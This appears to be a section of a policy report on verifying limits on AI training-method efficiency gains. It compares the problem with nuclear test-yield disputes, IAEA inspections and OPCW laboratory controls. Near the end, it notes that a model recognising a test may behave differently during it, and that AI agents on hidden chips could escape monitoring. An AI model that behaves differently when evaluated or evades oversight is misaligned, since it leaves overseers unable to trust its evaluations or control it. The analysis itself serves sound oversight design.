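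The American centre belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which is mainly a standards body. In 2024 Congress provided up to $10 million to set up the centre's predecessor, less than the $14.6 million estimated earlier for 148 checks. But the centre could work with the Department of Energy's weapons laboratories, which have cleared staff, classified networks and some of the world's largest supercomputers. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, has more than 44,000 AMD accelerators, so checkers would have to adapt programs written for Nvidia chips. Mistakes in adapting them could make a method look less efficient than it is.

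The staffing also looks manageable. If each of the 148 checks took 230 hours, the earlier estimate for a difficult one, the total would be about 34,000 hours, or 19 people working full time. The UK institute has more than 100 technical staff. However, the two institutes have mostly studied what finished models can do, such as whether they help with cyberattacks. Improving an unfamiliar optimiser is a different skill, and there seems to be no public example of either institute re-measuring a method's gain. They could run the blind trial described earlier to find out how well their staff would do.

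The largest gap is the lack of guaranteed access. Developers give both institutes access to models under voluntary agreements, and neither institute can compel a company to hand over its training code. Voluntary access may work while companies want credit for cooperating, but a company with a gain of 1.67× could decline. Legislation to compel access would therefore have to come before any new chips.

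### Measuring directly or licensing others

A government could license private firms to measure gains instead of building a large laboratory. The firms could pay higher salaries than the civil service and expand quickly when filings increased. Several firms with different experience might also find settings that a single government team would miss. The main risk is that researchers would look for the most lenient firm.

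Letting verifiers propose their own methods, as California does, would make this easy. In the running example, a licensed firm that used the ordinary baseline would report 1.67×, while one that used the better-tuned baseline would report 1.5×, which is not above the limit. Both measurements are competent, but the researchers would hire the second firm. The regulator therefore has to set the baseline and the minimum search, even if private firms do the rest. According to a California Assembly analysis, an earlier version of SB 813 had a state commission write standards for auditors, but the enacted law does not create that commission.

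Licensing also costs the regulator money. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reports that the state's Government Operations Agency expected to spend $5–10 million a year on an earlier version of the auditor scheme. That money would cover administration but no measurement.

A mixed system seems better than either extreme. The regulator would assign a licensed firm to each filing it wanted to check, pay the firm from a levy, and repeat some of the measurements in its own laboratory. The European Commission can already choose who does the checking, through its power to appoint independent experts. It expects outside evaluators to use inconsistent methods at first, so the regulator would also need enough expertise to settle disagreements between them.

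The American practice of repeating 15% of car tests would be too little on its own. If the regulator checked 15% of 200 filings at random and had an even chance of exposing each understated gain it checked, it would miss all five in the earlier example 68% of the time. The 15% rate is also below the 20% that deterred understatement in that example. The regulator's repeats would be more useful for judging the licensed firms, because a few large discrepancies could justify withdrawing a licence.

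For the largest laboratories, the regulator could instead keep its own evaluators on site, much like the international auditors in the draft treaty. The evaluators could follow a project from the start, read discarded results and notice if researchers stopped using the certified settings. This would help with the hardest kind of understatement, because the evaluators might learn which settings the researchers avoided testing before a certificate was due.

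Evaluators who spend years with the same team may come to share its goals and may hope to work there later. Boeing's representatives had a more direct conflict, since Boeing already employed them. The regulator should pay its evaluators, move them regularly and make them wait before joining a laboratory they have checked. An early version of AB 1405 barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The enacted law bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit.

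## An international body and checking across borders

Even if a national regulator measured every gain accurately, a rival government would want its own evidence, because the regulator works for a state that may prefer low figures. The rival would ask three questions:

- Are the declared gains right?
- Did the other country declare every result?
- Would both countries' laboratories get the same gain for the same method?

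Replication can show whether a declared gain is right and whether two laboratories agree, but it can't reveal a result that nobody declared, because a checker can only repeat a measurement on a method that someone has handed over. An international body would therefore need laboratories and also ways to search for hidden research.

The United States and the Soviet Union spent 16 years on a similar problem. In 1974 they agreed to limit the size of their nuclear tests, but they disputed how large the tests were.

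### The 150-kiloton limit

The *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1974), usually called the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, banned underground weapon tests with a yield above 150 kilotons, starting in March 1976. Yield is the energy an explosion releases, expressed as the equivalent weight of TNT. Each country was to monitor the other with its own equipment, mostly seismometers, and promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring. According to *Seismic methods for verifying test ban treaties*, detecting and identifying a test of this size was easy, but estimating its yield was "remarkably contentious".

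American seismologists estimated yields from magnitude, a logarithmic measure of the size of the seismic waves. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, give the formula for large explosions at the American test site in Nevada, where m is the magnitude of the waves that travel through the body of the Earth:

log₁₀(yield in kilotons) = 1.25m − 4.95

The formula did not suit the main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan. Hot rock deep under Nevada absorbs much of a wave's energy, while the cold, solid rock under Kazakhstan transmits it well, as the Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988) explains. (The office advised the US Congress on technical questions.) A Soviet test therefore looked larger than an American test of the same yield. To correct for this, analysts subtracted a fixed amount from the Soviet magnitude, and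 the result depended heavily on how much they subtracted. Some large Soviet tests after 1976 had a magnitude of about 6.2:

| Correction subtracted from a magnitude of 6.2 | Yield from the formula |
|---|---|
| None | 630 kilotons |
| 0.2, which the US government adopted in 1977 | 355 kilotons |
| 0.45, the best estimate of Evernden and Marsh for the Kazakhstan site | 173 kilotons |

Studies inside the Defense Department had shown the difference between the sites in the early 1970s, but the government rejected them. In 1977 it finally accepted a correction of 0.2, though the evidence already pointed to at least 0.40, and it never explained the choice. Surface waves provided an independent check, because the deep rock hardly affects them. For 33 Soviet tests, the uncorrected formula gave yields three to four times as high as the surface waves did.

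Even with the larger correction, the estimates for five of the tests averaged about 175 kilotons, above the 150-kiloton limit. Evernden and Marsh thought these tests could have been small violations, but that local rock or slight errors in the formula could also explain the estimates. If a country conducts many tests at exactly 150 kilotons, random error will also make about half of them appear slightly larger. The Office of Technology Assessment found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had best estimates above the limit, and that the same methods put a similar number of American tests above it. It concluded that the Soviet tests were consistent with compliance. The Reagan administration had told Congress in 1987 that several of them were a "likely violation".

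The dispute also held up data that could have helped settle it. The treaty required both countries to exchange geological data and the yields of some calibration tests, but only after ratification. The US Senate did not ratify it, partly because senators doubted that anyone could measure Soviet yields well enough. The exchange would not have fully satisfied the doubters, because the treaty gave neither side a way to confirm the yields the other declared. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* reports that the administration refused to ratify until the Soviet Union agreed to better verification, while the Soviet Union refused to negotiate further.

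### The joint experiment and the 1990 protocol

The two governments broke the deadlock by measuring explosions together. At their December 1987 summit they agreed to the Joint Verification Experiment, with one test at each country's site and scientists from both countries present, according to the Reagan Library (1988). They carried out the tests in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and in Kazakhstan on 14 September.

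The Americans wanted to demonstrate a system called CORRTEX. Technicians lower a cable into a hole drilled next to the one that holds the bomb. When the bomb explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and equipment on the surface records how fast the cable gets shorter. The speed of the shock wave and the properties of the rock give the yield. The US government claimed the result would be within a factor of 1.3 of the true yield 95% of the time, for yields above 50 kilotons. For a reading of 150 kilotons, the range would be 115 to 195. The government put the uncertainty of its seismic estimates at a factor of two, or 75 to 300 kilotons for the same reading, although most seismologists thought newer methods could reduce this to about 1.5.

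The Nevada test cost $25 million, and its only purpose was to demonstrate the monitoring, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*. The Soviet hosts let the Americans bring their own drilling rig to Kazakhstan so that the hole would meet American standards. Scientists from the two countries' weapons laboratories met and worked together for the first time, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. The experiment also tested seismic estimates of yield. In *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, Sykes and Ekstrom (1989) estimated the Soviet explosion at 113 kilotons from seismic waves alone, using formulas that predated the test.

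The treaty entered into force on 11 December 1990, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits this to the success of the joint experiment. Better relations between the two countries probably also helped. A new protocol let each side measure the other's tests on site if the planned yield was above 50 kilotons, and inspect the site if it was above 35. The verifying country could bring its own sensors, recorders and power supply. It could also collect rock samples and watch the host's workers fill the holes.

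Some of the less well-known clauses would be useful in a rule on gain. The testing country had to announce a test 200 days ahead, and the verifying country then had 20 days to choose what it would measure. It normally couldn't change that choice later, and the testing country did not have to postpone the test if the verifying country's equipment failed. Each country was also entitled to practise measuring. If the other side conducted fewer than two tests above 50 kilotons in any of the first five years, the verifying country could instead measure two of the largest tests below that size.

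### What a limit on gain could copy, and what it couldn't

The most useful lesson is to compare instruments before anyone makes an accusation. American and Chinese laboratories could both measure the gains of published methods such as Muon, share their settings and find out why their figures differ, without revealing any secrets. The Nevada test cost as much as about 160 of the most thorough searches, at the earlier estimate of $155,000 each. The laboratories could also start without waiting for a treaty. *Verifying a Nuclear Test Ban* (1988) describes how the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American group, began installing seismometers around the Soviet test site with the Soviet Academy of Sciences in July 1986, two years before the governments' joint experiment.

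These comparisons could reveal an error like the geological one. Suppose Chinese checkers use Huawei chips and American checkers use Nvidia chips, and each team has tuned the baseline for its own machines. A method might consistently look 10% better in one country than in the other. Once both sides knew this, they could correct for it, as seismologists eventually did for Kazakhstan.

The comparison with nuclear testing is much weaker in other ways. An explosion has one yield, whereas the gain from a method depends on the best settings anyone could find, so later tests can show that the gain was larger than first measured. Weapons designers could, however, do something similar to understating a gain by testing a warhead at reduced yield and inferring how it would perform at full yield. Some experts thought a test at one-third to one-half of the design yield was enough, which would have let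 a country develop warheads of 300 to 450 kilotons without exceeding the 150-kiloton limit on tests. Other experts disagreed. Researchers could similarly test a method at small scale and expect a larger gain at large scale.

It is also easier to measure a bomb's yield without learning how the bomb works than to measure a training method's gain without learning how the method works. The protocol required the testing country to disclose the canister's outside dimensions and describe the surrounding rock, but inspectors measured only the shock wave outside the canister. Anyone checking a training method has to run it and usually has to change its settings too.

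Most importantly, a large explosion can be detected from far away. In 1988, existing seismic networks outside the Soviet Union could monitor Soviet tests above 10 kilotons with high confidence. An evader might muffle a smaller test by setting it off in a large underground cavity, but a 5-kiloton test in salt would need a cavity at least 43 metres in radius. Developing a new weapon also took an average of 5 to 10 tests, so a secret programme would have had to avoid detection repeatedly.

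A small training run gives off no comparable signal. A server with eight H100s draws at most about 10 kilowatts, roughly as much as an electric shower. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of this size in the world, and about half of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue needed no more computing capacity than such a cluster provides. CORRTEX had the same limitation, since it could measure a declared explosion but could not find a secret one.

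### Comparing the operator's figures with the inspector's

The IAEA has long checked figures that others declare. The operator of a nuclear plant measures its own material and reports the amount. Inspectors then measure a random sample of the items with their own instruments, or send small specimens to the agency's laboratory, and compare the results with the operator's figures.

Suppose an operator declares 200 containers, each with 2 kilograms of plutonium. Inspectors measure 20 of them and find an average of 10 grams less than declared, which gives an estimated shortfall of 2 kilograms across all 200. If measurement error typically changes the difference for a single container by 20 grams, the error in the estimated total is about 200 × 20 ÷ √20, or 900 grams. The estimated shortfall is more than twice that, so it deserves an investigation, even though a 10-gram difference in one container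 would be within normal measurement error.

A similar comparison could expose a habit of understating gains, even if no single certificate looks suspicious. Suppose checkers re-measure the gains on 40 certificates from one country and get results that are on average 6% above the certified ones. If the difference for a single certificate typically varies by 15 percentage points, the error in the average is about 2.4 points, so chance would be unlikely to explain the 6%.

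A certificate could understate the gain without dishonesty, because good checkers tune longer than researchers do and should usually find a slightly higher gain. The authority would need to know the normal difference, which it could estimate from published methods whose inventors had no reason to understate the gain. It could also compare countries. If American certificates were 3% too low and Chinese certificates 12% too low, or the reverse, officials could ask why one country's certificates understated the gain by more.

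The comparison with nuclear inspection is less useful for finding a single dangerous training method. Inspectors track the total amount of missing plutonium because many small thefts can supply enough for a bomb. But a single false certificate can hide a training method's 10× gain, even if the other 199 certificates are accurate.

Nuclear safeguards have also failed to establish whether a country's declaration was complete. Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors regularly checked the material that Iraq had declared, while Iraq secretly developed ways to enrich uranium, partly at Tuwaitha, the same complex the inspectors were visiting. After the war revealed the programme, the IAEA's board approved a model agreement in 1997 that gives inspectors more information and wider access, including the right to take environmental samples. Swabs from a wall can reveal traces of uranium long after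 the work has ended, but a training run leaves no such residue, and its logs are easy to delete.

### Sending the same sample to several laboratories

The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with distrust between laboratories. If inspectors need a sample analysed away from the site, at least two designated laboratories must analyse it. These are national laboratories that must keep passing proficiency tests to remain designated. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the inspections, also sends control samples whose contents it knows, so it can tell whether a laboratory has missed a chemical or reported one that isn't there.

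An authority could also use controls when checking training methods. It would send two or three laboratories the method it wanted to check along with some methods with known gains, as in the blind trial described earlier. It could use the results to update its estimate of d, the chance that a check exposes an understated gain. By including controls with almost no gain, it could also identify a laboratory that found large gains where there were none.

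When laboratories get different results, the authority should use the highest gain that the others can reproduce with the same settings. Averaging suits physical measurements such as a yield, because the random errors in independent measurements partly cancel. The Office of Technology Assessment calculated that three independent methods, each uncertain by a factor of two, have a combined uncertainty of only a factor of 1.5. But if three laboratories measured the optimiser in the running example and got 1.33×, 1.43× and 1.67×, the average would be 1.48×, just below the illustrative limit of 1.5×, even though one laboratory had shown that the method exceeds it. If each laboratory had an independent 50% chance of finding the better settings, there would be an 88% chance that at least one of the three found them.

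Agreement between laboratories doesn't guarantee that a government will accept the result. After the 2018 nerve-agent attack in Salisbury, designated laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical. Russia's foreign minister then claimed that a Swiss laboratory had found a different agent, BZ. The OPCW explained that a precursor of BZ came from one of its own control samples. Any system of controls needs a clear public explanation beforehand, or a government that dislikes the result can use the controls to cause confusion.

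The national AI institutes have begun to compare their test methods, but only for finished models. In November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes jointly tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B as a pilot for what was then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In a later exercise, members of the network used more than 6,000 translated prompts to test the safeguards of two models in ten languages. They found that the reliability of automated grading, compared with human review, varied between languages. A third exercise, on AI agents, focused on problems of method rather than the models' results.

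These exercises are useful practice, and they suggest that even friendly institutes need to agree on the details of a test before comparing scores. But they don't show how closely two institutes would agree on a gain, because none of them measured a training method. China is also not in the network, so the two countries whose agreement matters most have not taken part in these tests together.

### The institutions in the draft agreement

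In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the Executive Council would initially consist of the United States and China and could later admit other powerful states. The technical body's Research Controls division would be responsible for research.

*Article IX*, from If Anyone Builds It, sets out how this division would share the work with national governments. Each country would have a domestic agency that kept in touch with researchers in related fields, explained which research was restricted and penalised violations. The division would develop the international checks, which could include interviewing researchers who had worked on restricted topics or were working on closely related ones, monitoring where they lived and worked, and placing auditors in organisations such as former AI companies. It would report its findings to the Executive Council while keeping as much sensitive information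 confidential as possible.

The interviews look affordable. If 10,000 researchers each had a half-day interview once a year, the division would need about 23 full-time interviewers, or 45 if one American and one Chinese official attended every interview. Monitoring where thousands of scientists live and work would be much more intrusive, and some governments would welcome an excuse to do it.

The draft has no equivalent of the designated laboratories, but they could fit into it without much difficulty. The domestic agency would receive the certificates and make the first measurements. The Research Controls division would maintain the common baseline, prepare the controls and choose which methods to re-measure. The United States and China would each run a laboratory to check the other's certificates, and a third country acceptable to both could host another. Smaller members of the agreement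 might want that third laboratory even more, since otherwise they would have to trust the two powers to check each other strictly.

The drafters would also need to decide what happens when the laboratories disagree. A two-member council has no majority to settle a dispute over whether an American method has a gain of 1.4× or 1.67×. The 1990 protocol set defaults in advance for some deadlocks. If a country changed the design of a test and the two sides could not agree on a new schedule within 15 days, that country had to wait at least 180 days from the date of the change. A rule on gain could suspend work on a disputed method for a fixed period while both sides tried to reproduce the higher figure, and clear the method if they failed.

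### Inspectors who inflate the figure or copy the method

An inspecting country might benefit from finding a gain above the limit, because its rival would then have to stop. An inflated figure can last for years, whether or not anyone intends to deceive. In American estimates of Soviet nuclear test yields, for example, officials kept a correction that made the Soviet Union look guilty, even though their own government's scientists had evidence against it.

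Inflated gains should be easier to expose than inflated yields. The Soviet Union could not repeat a five-year-old explosion to prove its size, but a country that claims a gain of 1.67× can be required to supply the settings, and the accused country can rerun them. If both countries have already agreed on the baseline, the inspectors can't inflate the gain by tuning the baseline badly. The accused researchers would also have a strong reason to look for mistakes. A false low figure is more dangerous because exposing it depends on settings that nobody has tried.

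A hostile inspector could do more damage by asking for too many checks, repeatedly choosing a rival's most promising permitted projects and delaying them for months. Rules based on the 1990 protocol could limit each country to a fixed number of checks a year, allow it 20 days to choose each one, and bar it from extending a check because its own equipment had failed.

Stopping inspectors from learning the method is harder. Both delegations at the Joint Verification Experiment included intelligence agents, according to the Nevada Test Site Oral History Project's *Interview with Troy Wade* (2004). The protocol that followed assumed that visitors would look around. The host's staff watched the inspectors install their cables, and received a copy of their survey data and, if the recordings were digital, a description of the software needed to read them. These precautions also helped the inspectors,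 because they made it harder for the host to claim afterwards that the measurement was faulty.

Watching inspectors does not stop them from memorising a short update rule. Until the two countries have a data centre that both trust, each might do better to allow only the blind tuning described earlier, even though it would miss some hidden handicaps. Missing some may be acceptable for most methods, because a country that had learned its rival's best methods through inspections could use them immediately if the agreement collapsed.

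### Finding research that nobody declared

Scher's catalogue of 28 mechanisms deals mainly with the question that replication can't settle. Eight would help find or deter covert projects, 12 apply to declared organisations and five apply to declared chips. The other three would limit the spread of methods, data and AI systems that could do the research. Scher considers three kinds of violator: a secret state project, a well-known company that usually obeys the law, and academics or small groups with few resources. A mechanism that works well against one of these may be useless against another.

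| Mechanism | What it could reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers | A secret project, or a better run that a company hid | Somebody with knowledge has to come forward |
| Intelligence gathering | Hiring, chip rentals or communications | Research needs few chips and leaves little physical trace |
| International search warrants | Notes, code and experiment logs | Inspectors need to know where to look |
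| Review of training code on monitored clusters | A new method that nobody declared | Covers only monitored chips |
| Tests for unexplained capability gains | A model that is better than its declared inputs suggest | Developers may have an innocent explanation |

Scher ranks whistleblowers first among the ways to detect covert projects. Their value depends on how many people know about the project. If 50 people work on a secret project and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 64%. But a state would choose loyal staff and watch them closely, so the true chance might be much lower.

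Intelligence agencies can look for projects that have no whistleblower. Arms control treaties since the 1970s have allowed countries to monitor each other with their own satellites and sensors. Scher expects intelligence gathering and whistleblowers to be the most effective ways to find covert work. The agencies would have fewer physical signs to look for than they did with nuclear weapons, because data centres and chips are the only input to AI research with a notable physical footprint. They could also follow the scientific literature, as the IAEA already does. This might catch an academic who publishes on principle but is unlikely to catch a state laboratory.

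Suspicion could then lead to a search. Researchers tend to write down their ideas and results, so their files often contain evidence. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve warrants. This should make it harder for a government to protect its own laboratory, and for a rival to search without good reason. An official from the researcher's own country could similarly attend interviews to prevent misconduct, but the official's presence might frighten a researcher who had something to report.

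Reviewing the code for training on monitored clusters is the most promising mechanism for a limit on gain. It comes first on Scher's list for declared chips. Researchers working in secret might discover a method on a few hidden chips, but they would want a large cluster to make full use of it, and the authority would monitor nearly all of the large clusters. Reviewers would compare each training run's code with the methods the authority already knew and ask about anything new. They wouldn't need to measure a new method's gain to see that nobody had filed a certificate for it.

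Suppose the optimiser's developers never declared it and could use it only on 16 unmonitored H100s, which limits them to about 2×10^23 FLOP in a year. With a gain of 1.67×, the result would match a baseline run of about 3.3×10^23 FLOP, a third of the draft's ceiling of 10^24. Reaching the ceiling in a year would require a gain of 5×. Review on monitored clusters would therefore greatly reduce the value of an ordinary undeclared method, though several methods used together might reach 5×.

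This protection fails if a state can hide a larger cluster. With 1,000 hidden H100s, it could perform more than 10^25 FLOP in a year and exceed the ceiling without any new method. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest challenge for the whole system, and better measurement of gains would not solve it.

Developers might also try to disclose a hidden method by filing a certificate that understates its gain. The authority could then send the method to the designated laboratories. Code review would thus turn some undeclared results into declared ones, which checkers can test.

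Tests for unexplained capability gains check whether the compute, methods and data in a developer's declaration can account for the finished model's performance. If they can't, the developer may have left something out. Small omissions would be very hard to detect. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, a secret gain of 1.67× makes a model look about five and a half months ahead of its time. A 10× gain would make it look about two years ahead, which evaluators would have a better chance of noticing.

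Researchers can't yet predict accurately how a model's inputs affect its abilities. Better training data could also explain a strong result, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently during it. Scher therefore treats an unexplained improvement as a reason to investigate rather than as proof, and ranks these tests 11th of the 12 mechanisms for declared organisations. The tests also require access to the model, so a state can avoid them by never releasing its best model.

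AI agents could weaken several of these mechanisms. If agents did most of the work, the secret project might need five people instead of 50, and the chance that somebody reported it in a given year would fall from 64% to about 10%. There would also be fewer researchers to interview and less hiring to notice. Scher proposes monitoring what people ask AI models to do and restricting monitored chips to approved models. Agents on hidden chips would escape both controls, and running them takes relatively few chips. Scher also proposes limits on developing such AI systems, which would be easier to enforce before the systems exist than after somebody has copied one.
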